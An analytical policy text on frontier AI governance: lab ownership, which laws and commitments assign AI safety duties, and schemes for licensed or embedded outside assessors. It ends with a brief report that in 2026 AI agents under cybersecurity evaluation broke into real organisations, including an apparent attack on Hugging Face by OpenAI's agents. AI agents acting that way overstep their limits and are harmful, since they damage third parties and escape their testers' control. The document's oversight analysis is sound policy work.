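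Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour to their legal structures in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its charitable parent, which funds causes such as medical research. Anthropic's trust receives no profits, so the company has to justify such a contract on the basis of its mission of developing AI safely.

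This is plausible, but there is little evidence that the structures decided the outcome. Eldar and Ørberg do not show that Anthropic's trust took part in the decision, and the company's managers may simply have acted on strong convictions. OpenAI also negotiated with the Pentagon over safety constraints, so the two companies differed only in degree.

Anthropic also did not reject all national-security work. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and that Anthropic had placed engineers in the agency. When a model runs on a classified system, its developer may see little of what officials do with it. The agency should then be mainly responsible for preventing misuse, and an inspector with security clearance should check its logs. The developer would still have to tell the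 agency what its tests found.

### Should the state own the laboratories?

If the government had owned Anthropic, it could not have lost this argument, because the company would have had no independent right to refuse. Few American officials have proposed a complete takeover, but The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. In June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies, and the government had already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

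The Cairo Review predicts that the state will increase its control in stages. It would first require information from the companies, then require them to get permission for some training or releases, and later build its own secure projects with them. It would nationalise them outright only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. The companies would probably remain private but come to resemble arms manufacturers, with much secret work and one dominant customer.

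The best argument for nationalisation is that it would let people who can see the evidence and do not answer to investors decide whether the laboratory should stop. Officials would no longer need a company's consent to test a model. Voters could remove the government responsible for a reckless release. If a statute gave the president permanent control of the board, constitutional rights might also protect people who dealt with the laboratory, as they protected Michael Lebron.

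However, the state would then have to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. The split gave commercial power stations an outside regulator, but the department that owned the national laboratories still oversaw the safety of most of their work. The government would also have reasons to rush an AI model, above all competition with China. An energy secretary under pressure to deliver a military system may be no more cautious than a chief executive under pressure from shareholders.

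Nationalisation could also leave a laboratory with fewer people who know how to make models safe. The Cairo Review suggests that a Chinese laboratory under direct state control might lose its best researchers and work more slowly, and American researchers can change employers at least as easily. Nationalisation might also persuade a rival state that the laboratory was a weapons project, and lead that state to speed up its own work. A slower laboratory could be safer if its rivals slowed down too, but a takeover by one government gives them no reason to.

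A minority stake may combine the disadvantages of public and private ownership. Suppose the government held 10% of an AI company worth $1.5 trillion. If a long halt reduced the company's value by a tenth, the public stake would lose $15 billion on paper. The Treasury would have a reason to oppose the halt, but the company would remain private under *Lebron*, and officials would have no automatic right to inspect its models. Taxpayers would benefit from a share of the profits, though a tax could achieve the same without making the regulator a shareholder.

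If the government wants control, a share with a veto but no dividends would suit it better. It obtained such a "golden share" in US Steel in 2025. In an AI company, a golden share could include the right to see test results and block a release. Anthropic's trust holds a similar share, which pays nothing but elects directors. To avoid repeating the confusion over Fable 5, Congress would have to name the official who used the veto and require reasons for each decision.

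States also have considerable power over AI companies in which they own no shares. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways in which governments can restrain these companies, including compulsory outside testing and limits on their access to chips or electricity. Governments can also strengthen the same companies with subsidies, priority for computing power or protection from competition law. A government may well do both at once, so its closeness to a company does not show which of them has more power over the other.

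Kim points to genetically modified crops as a technology that governments controlled without building it. Governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and required developers to show first that they were safe. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI model can do harm before release, but it shows that a regulator can put the burden of proof on developers without owning them.

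Such a regulator would matter even more if a government took over a laboratory. It would need the power to halt a state model on the same evidence that would justify halting a private one, and its head should not answer to the department that owns the laboratory or the armed forces that use the laboratory's models.

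## Whom do AI safety laws and commitments name as responsible?

Suppose a European science ministry, a university in New York State and a Californian software company set up a nonprofit to train a large language model. Each partner appoints three of the nonprofit's nine directors. The nonprofit sells nothing, and the partners pay its bills directly, so it has no revenue. It trains the model using 2×10²⁶ operations (additions and multiplications) and puts it online for anyone in Europe or the United States to download. The company earns $30 billion a year from business software and trains no large models of its own.

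Whether anyone must test this model or report an accident with it depends on whom each law or commitment names as responsible. The EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima code cover whoever performs a given activity. In California and New York, responsibility also depends on the developer's size. A Council of Europe treaty distinguishes public authorities from private actors. The Seoul commitments of 2024 cover only the organisations that signed them.

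### Whoever supplies the model

The AI Act assigns its main duties by function, placing them on the "provider". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, defines a provider as any person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. The Act also applies to the EU's own institutions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 23*.

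*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) says the Act's wording about having a system developed needs careful reading. Under that wording, a ministry that pays a contractor to build a model and releases it under the ministry's name is the provider, even though it did not train the model itself.

In the example, the nonprofit releases the model under its own name, so it is the provider. If the partners had worked together without creating a separate body, the provider would typically be whoever coordinated the work, or the consortium as a whole. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that this depends on the case, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the contracts matter. The partners therefore have some freedom to decide who carries the duties, and may choose the partner with the least to lose.

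A provider has more duties if its model may pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The nonprofit's model uses 20 times as many, so it passes the threshold when training is 5% complete. The nonprofit must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reasonably foreseeing this. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. Releasing a model under an open-source licence excuses a provider from some paperwork, but not if the model may pose a systemic risk.

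Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require safeguards, order a recall and impose fines. Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The nonprofit can therefore be fined even with no revenue. It may be unable to pay, but the article does not require the founders to pay instead.

Responsibility can also move along the supply chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the providers of foundation models from those who fine-tune them, build them into products or use them. If the software company trained the nonprofit's model further using more than a third of the original computing power, or about 6.7×10²⁵ operations, it would become a provider itself. Below that threshold, it would be responsible for any AI system it sold, but the nonprofit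 would remain the provider of the model.

### How sector returns in Europe

The Act's exemptions also depend mostly on the activity, but they benefit some sectors more than others. The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. Companies and universities can both use this exemption, though universities will need it more often. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security, whatever type of organisation uses them. If the ministry passed the nonprofit's model to the army, a targeting system built on it would fall outside the Act, even if a private contractor ran the system.

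Another gap is that the Act covers a provider only if it supplies its model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, says that nonprofits can engage in commercial activity, depending on how regularly they supply the product, what it is and what they intend. Our nonprofit could argue that a single gift to science is not commercial. The Commission could reply that a software company would hardly have paid for a third of the work unless it expected to profit from it. If the nonprofit won, it would have no obligations under the Act for its model, however powerful the model was.

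Under the EU AI Act, public bodies and companies can face different penalties for breaking the rules on AI systems, such as a program that ranks benefit claims. Article 99 lets each member state decide to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. The EU's data protection supervisor can fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for using a prohibited system, while a company could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, makes no exception for public bodies, so the Commission could in principle fine a ministry that released such a model.

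The Hiroshima code is broader, but weaker because it is voluntary. The G7 governments published it in October 2023 for "organizations" developing the most advanced AI systems, and they invite academia, civil society, business and the public sector to endorse it. The nonprofit fits this description. The code's eleven actions include testing models, securing them and sharing information about incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has collected reports from participating developers since 2025, but it cannot penalise a developer that stops following the code.

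### Whoever is large enough

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely it follows SB 53.

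Both laws define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. The table compares their duties, based on the Californian text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

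| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | The same |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments for the public and the state | No | Yes |
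| Pay a civil penalty for breaking these rules | No | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

The nonprofit has used twice the threshold computing power but has no revenue, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short description of the model and report incidents. If it does neither, the attorneys general cannot seek the penalties in the table, because those apply only to large developers. A victim cannot sue under the New York law either.

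In California, employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a frontier developer, even a smaller one, that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger. New York has no such protection, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. The nonprofit's testers might still have trouble using California's protection if they were on loan from the university, because the law restrains only frontier developers and a university that demoted a tester could say that it was not a frontier developer.

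The definition of catastrophic risk may also leave out the earlier example of a model that helps an amateur break into hospital computers. Both laws cover only a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out an attack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. An amateur directing the attack step by step would probably count as human oversight, so even a large developer might not have to plan for such an attack.

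### Affiliates, universities and governments

Under both laws, the nonprofit's size depends on who controls it. They define an affiliate as someone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, but neither defines control. The software company appoints only three of the nine directors, so it probably doesn't control the nonprofit, and in that case the company's $30 billion doesn't count. If the company appointed five directors, the nonprofit would become a large developer without any change in the model. Steptoe suggests that affiliates might include major investors, which could make the nonprofit a large developer even with its present board.

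Whether the nonprofit has revenue depends on how its funding is recorded. If the ministry gave it a $600 million grant instead of paying its bills, the nonprofit might pass the threshold, because charities usually record grants as revenue and neither law defines "revenue".

New York's first version would have avoided this uncertainty by defining a large developer by whether it had spent $100 million on computing power. If a chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 2×10²⁶ operations take about 139 million chip-hours and cost $278 million. At that cost, the nonprofit would have been a large developer regardless of who appointed its board. The change to revenue exempts startups that are spending investors' money, but also a heavily funded nonprofit.

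The first version also prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version leaves this out. It requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, including any requirement to halt a release, but does not specify when a framework must require a halt.

New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities while they do academic research. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) found no broad equivalent in California. If the university in the example had trained the model itself as research, it would have had no duties under New York's law. The nonprofit doesn't qualify for the exemption because it is a separate body. New York also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that supplies the state's universities with computing power, and doesn't limit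 that exemption to research. Empire AI therefore doesn't have to report accidents with any model it trains, though a similar organisation not named in the law would.

New York's law also limits "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a ministry that trained the model itself would have no duties. California's law doesn't define the word. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), a case about a different statute, California's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" but that the operators of charter schools, which are publicly funded and privately managed, were. On that reasoning, the nonprofit is a person, and a government agency probably isn't.

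Neither law counts the federal government's lawful activity as a source of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A laboratory that works for the Pentagon could therefore avoid some duties, but only those it could not meet without breaching its contract. The federal government may also challenge the state laws as a whole. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an executive order from December 2025 that suggests several ways to do this.

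### Public authorities and private actors

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its AI convention on 17 May 2024. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. The convention binds the states that ratify it, not the organisations that build AI.

Article 3 requires states to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. States must also address the risks from other private actors, but can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to them or take other suitable measures. The treaty therefore separates public from private actors, but groups public authorities' contractors with the authorities themselves.

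The ministry in the example is clearly a public authority. If it hired the nonprofit to translate documents for the courts, the nonprofit would be acting on the ministry's behalf and the convention would apply in full. If it only paid for a third of a research project, the nonprofit would probably be an ordinary private actor. A government could therefore keep an AI project under the weaker rules by funding it as a partner instead of commissioning it.

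The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A test might lose that exemption if the model unexpectedly reached the live internet and read patients' records.

Druzin and his co-authors argue that states have a wider duty anyway. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify waiting when the harm could be irreversible, and conclude that states must regulate AI if it might cause human extinction. If they are right, a state could not excuse a gap in its laws by saying that no treaty named the nonprofit. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is disputed. A general duty to regulate also leaves each state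 to choose which organisations to regulate.

### Whoever signed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, presented the commitments as promises from companies. But one of the sixteen was the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre that belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and makes the Falcon models. The commitments refer to "organisations", so the institute made the same promises as Google and Meta.

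A list of names avoids disputes over definitions, but it becomes less useful as organisations change. Inflection AI signed two months after its founders and most of its staff had left for Microsoft. In 2024 the name "OpenAI" covered both a charity and its subsidiary, and the list doesn't show whether the charity's board or the company's managers had to keep the promise. Organisations founded after the list was written are not on it. If the software company had signed before it helped set up the nonprofit, it could say that the model belonged to someone else.

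The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. None of the other five texts explicitly gives developers this duty. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, signatories should decide whether the risks are acceptable before they proceed, but signing it is also voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the Seoul commitments and later retreated from their pause pledges. Deciding whether to stop may be the task that most needs to be assigned to someone, but it depends mainly on promises that developers can withdraw.

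### What the nonprofit owes

The table assumes that no partner controls the nonprofit and that neither it nor any of the partners has signed a voluntary commitment.

| Text | Who has duties | What they owe | Tasks that fall on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The nonprofit, if the release counts as commercial | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Compensation; halting the model, unless the Commission orders it |
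| SB 53 | The nonprofit | Basic facts, honest statements, incident reports and protection of whistleblowers | Setting limits, testing, security, halting and compensation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The nonprofit | Basic facts, honest statements and incident reports | Setting limits, testing, security, halting and compensation |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Rules for the ministry and anyone working on its behalf; suitable measures for others | All six tasks, until a state passes them on |
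| Hiroshima code | No one | Nothing binding | All six tasks |
| Seoul commitments | No one | Nothing | All six tasks |

Only the EU requires the nonprofit to test its model. The Commission can order a recall, but this would help little because nobody can take back copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission would have to act during training or shortly before release, when it may have little information beyond the nonprofit's own notification.

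Victims would have to seek compensation under other laws. New York's law leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured patient could still sue for negligence. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which could encourage members of a partnership to blame one another. Europe's new product liability rules cover software released after 9 December 2026, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The nonprofit could therefore argue that its work was non-commercial to avoid both its safety duties and a claim for damages under these rules.

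### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover large AI developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses. They suggest, as an example, covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

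Their first argument is that training compute is becoming a worse measure of danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned before it answered and wrote code better than many larger models. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the compute another model used to generate training data, and two states might decide differently.

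A rule about models also does not cover dangers that arise elsewhere in the organisation. A company might let a spy steal a new training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its tests, or quietly abolish its safety committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, whose products can become unsafe overnight because of a failure inside the firm. Drug regulators, by contrast, can concentrate on the product because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill more dangerous.

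They are even more sceptical of regulating how AI is used. Under a bill that Texas considered in 2025, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. Such a business could not detect or correct a tendency to deceive that a model had acquired in training.

The main objection to the proposal is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less than the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would then be insufficient, but think the leaders would still pose distinctive risks. They see a possible intermediate step in a law that combines a compute threshold with broader duties for the organisation. SB 53 and RAISE come close to this, since the safety frameworks they require must cover internal governance and security as well as tests.

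The proposal has an advantage for hybrids because the regulator would examine an organisation's governance. If a charity gave up its power to halt a release, that would count as a change relevant to safety, even if no model had changed. The proposal also counts spending instead of revenue, so a nonprofit could not avoid it by giving its products away.

### Where does the developer end?

A law that regulates organisations has to define their boundaries. Suppose the nonprofit's programme costs $1.2 billion a year. If the partners pay the money into the nonprofit, the nonprofit's spending exceeds the $1 billion threshold and the law applies. If each partner instead pays $400 million of the bills directly, none of them reaches the threshold.

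Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to split up their spending, and note that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Courts can ignore the separation between a company and its owner when the owner abuses it, and bank regulators treat firms under common control as one. These methods would catch a developer that divided its laboratory among four shell companies, but they work less well for a ministry, a university and a company that are independent of one another and have legitimate reasons to work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "related entities acting in concert", and New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". That wording might cover the university and the company, though not the ministry.

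A similar gap appears when two organisations train a model in turn. Suppose the company used 0.9×10²⁶ operations and then handed the model to the university, which used another 1.1×10²⁶. On a literal reading, the company has not used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. The university has, but New York exempts it if the work was academic research. The finished model would be as powerful as the nonprofit's, but nobody would have to report an accident with it under New York law.

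Even where one company clearly controls the training, the affiliate rule only adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's and gives the affiliates no duties. The OpenAI Foundation is an affiliate of the company that trains OpenAI's models because it appoints the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but SB 53 requires the developer, not the committee, to follow the safety framework. Regulators could question the company's managers about a release even if only the committee could have stopped it against the managers' wishes.

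From January 2027, New York will require large developers to disclose who owns them. Privately held developers must name everyone with an interest of 5% or more, and publicly traded ones must name anyone with 50% or more. But ownership and control are separate at the companies for which this matters most. If an "interest" means a share of the profits, Anthropic will probably have no one to name. If it includes votes, Anthropic must name Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would not be named under either reading, although it elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth.

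The state can correct this without a new law, because the office that runs the scheme decides what else the statement must contain. The office could ask who appoints each director, who can halt a release, and who can overrule them.

For partnerships like the nonprofit, legislators could go further and require the partners to name one body that has both the money for safety work and the power to stop the model. If they named none, each partner would be responsible for all the duties. A small university might then refuse to join, which would be a loss for public research. To reduce that risk, the law could limit each partner's fines to its share of the budget and still let any partner halt the training.

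## Who is responsible when outside bodies test AI systems?

A developer that must test its own model has a reason to pass it. Government institutes can check the results, but they have small staffs and need the developer's consent. Some American scholars and legislators therefore want the government to license private or nonprofit assessors. But an assessor may miss a danger, keep quiet about one, or do damage while testing. In several 2026 tests of whether AI models could hack, the models broke into real organisations.

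### Licensed private regulators

Under the delegation model, the government decides who is fit to judge AI developers, and private bodies do the judging. Developers who submit gain something in return, such as a stronger position in court. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version with five steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
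2. Each licensed body publishes its own safety and security standards, and developers may choose a body and apply for its certificate.
3. The body audits each developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate.
4. A certified developer is protected from tort claims, meaning lawsuits for damages, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
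5. The commission audits the licensed bodies and can revoke the licence of one that overlooks violations.

Ball prefers this to a single government regulator partly because of lobbying. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, would press a central regulator to slow it down, while AI companies would press for the opposite. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips has support from both parties, yet it is underfunded and uses outdated computers.

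Because licensed bodies compete, developers may flock to the most lenient one. Ball proposes to counter this by making developers share the consequences. Suppose five developers use the same lenient body and one of them causes a disaster. If the commission revokes the body's licence, all five lose their protection from lawsuits. That risk should deter developers from using a body known to be lax.

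Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and the commission might hesitate to use it. If one body certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly every large developer to lawsuits at once, and the commission could be as reluctant to do that as governments are to let a big bank fail. A developer also can't easily see how strictly the body treats its other clients, and may learn that it was lax only after a rival's model has caused harm.

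### What the developer gains and the victim loses

Ball defends the protection from lawsuits by comparing AI to telephone and electricity services. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company is liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks developers need similar protection because people can misuse intelligence in even more ways than they can misuse a telephone. He adds that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese AI agent Manus, for instance, ran partly on a model from Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, even if its model had little to do with the harm.

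Ball also notes that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. But that programme pays victims from a fund, and his proposal would take away a lawsuit without creating a fund to replace it. If an amateur used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the amateur, who probably couldn't pay. To claim from the developer, the hospital would have to prove something close to gross negligence.

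Ball suggests two ways to limit the protection. It could cover only harm below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and let the victim try to prove otherwise. Both would leave more victims with a claim, but would give developers less reason to join.

Whether developers gain from joining the scheme depends on existing law. As a rough example, a developer with a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit over misuse has an expected annual loss of $20 million, so a $5 million certificate that protects it from such lawsuits is worth buying. If courts rarely hold developers liable for what users do, and the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is $2 million and the certificate is not worth buying. The scheme therefore attracts developers only where it takes strong claims away from victims.

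### The precedent in American finance

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman point to the stock market as a precedent. After the 1929 crash, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and recognised the exchanges as regulators of their own members, subject to government oversight. Today the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision.

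FINRA shows that private experts can police an industry for many years when a public agency backs them. It is a weaker precedent for the rest of Ball's proposal. A firm that trades for the American public generally has to join FINRA, so it cannot opt out or look for a more lenient body, and joining does not protect it from its customers' claims. The credit rating agencies are a closer precedent for competing assessors, because they had a reason to please the banks that chose them.

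Hadfield and Freedman want more from the state than Ball does. They argue that AI companies have technical knowledge that governments lack, but no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Only a government can set minimum requirements for everyone, decide who is liable, and grant or withdraw an assessor's licence. They warn that voluntary self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules by making an industry look accountable when it is not.

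Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed assessors. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper, though he says the views in it are his own. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill that became California's law on the subject. The people who have argued most fully for the proposal are therefore not independent of one another, though this does not make the proposal wrong.

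### What California enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, no longer contained the legal protection that mattered most to developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, shows that in 2025 the bill would have made a certificate a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the final law contains neither provision.

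Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which can be companies, nonprofits or academic institutions. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

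This gives developers a much weaker reason to volunteer for outside audits. Although a clean audit may help a developer in court, a victim may be able to use an audit that warned of a danger against the developer. A developer who suspects the results will be bad could decide it is safer not to request an audit.

The developer may pay the assessor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The assessor must not depend on the developer for its operations or management. The agency's procedures for suspending an assessor must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Each assessor must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. It may black out parts of this report to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must explain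 why.

The second law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits whether a developer's internal controls comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state. Auditors may not assess their own work. People who leave a developer's staff must wait 12 months before auditing anything for which they had material responsibility there.

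An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one, but only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start negotiating for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

The audit report goes to the developer and must describe the results, possible remedies, and anything the auditor could not examine. The law does not require anyone to publish it. An earlier draft of the law restricted when auditors could disclose confidential information, but the final version has no such rule, so what auditors may disclose will probably depend on their contract with the developer.

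Neither law clearly covers a nonprofit that only measures what a model can do. A test of whether a model can break into a computer is not obviously an audit of "internal controls", so the tester might not have to register. That would be convenient for small research groups, but the rules on independence would not apply to them.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in the summer of 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Each developer must undergo an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

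The developer hires and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the fee must not depend on the audit's outcome and that the developer and auditor must have no other financial interest in each other. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents.

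Illinois also lets the public see some of the results. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the developer must, within 30 days, publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The attorney general can therefore ask about a bad audit, which makes the developer accountable in Bovens's sense. The technology supplier Carahsoft puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims cannot sue under the Act.

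The main weakness is that the audit would help the public know whether a developer had kept its safety promises, but not whether those promises were good enough. Skadden describes an audit of whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate controls for doing so. Much of the Act requires developers to follow safety frameworks that they wrote themselves. A developer whose framework allowed it to release the hospital-hacking model could therefore pass the audit by following it.

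### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Its starting principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

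The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". A new federal task force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027. The accord says that its steps might one day become law.

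The accord treats all signatories' boards alike, but its fourth layer fits some signatories better than others. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the charity's board, not the company's. If OpenAI gave the job to a new committee of the company's board, the charity's committee might no longer be the first to see an outside evaluator's report. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace any director whose independence becomes a problem for him.

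Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei made this commitment for Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem during training, months before an annual auditor would arrive. But someone who sees the same colleagues every day may find it harder to write a damning report about them, and the company can ask the evaluator to leave.

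The table compares the arrangements from the assessor's side.

| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | Who can dismiss it | What it may disclose | Whether it is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Not fixed; Ball mentions philanthropy | The developer, by leaving; the commission, by revoking its licence | Each licensed body decides | It can lose its licence; ordinary law governs damages |
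| California | The developer, at market rates | The developer, under the contract; the state can suspend or remove it | Its methods and funding go to the state, its audit report to the developer | It can lose its status, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general |
| Illinois | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, which can choose another auditor | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | The Act gives victims no right to sue |
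| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | It reports to a board committee | The accord creates no liability |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | The company, by ending access | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement and ordinary law |

### If the assessor finds something dangerous

Suppose the tester who found the hospital weakness works for an outside assessor, and the developer plans to release the model in two weeks. Under California's rules, the assessor would tell the developer and suggest a remedy. The assessor's contract would determine whether it could also warn the hospitals.

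AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees when they report that the *auditor* has broken the rules, and SB 53 protects certain employees of the *developer* who report a catastrophic danger. If an auditor's managers decide to keep quiet about a danger in the developer's model, an employee of the auditor who wants to report it may have no protection unless another law provides it.

The Illinois audit would probably come too late, because the developer could release the model and publish the auditor's summary months afterwards. Under the accord, the finding should reach a committee of the board, which could press for a delay. Ball's licensed body would have more power, since it could withdraw the certificate and expose the developer to lawsuits over misuse from then on. But if developers were its main source of income, withdrawing the certificate would lose it a paying client.

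In every case, the developer still decides whether to stop. The assessor can make a release more embarrassing or expensive, but cannot prevent it.

### The break-ins of 2026

All these arrangements treat the assessor as someone who looks for danger. The incidents of 2026 happened during the tests themselves.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked a few days earlier. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation.

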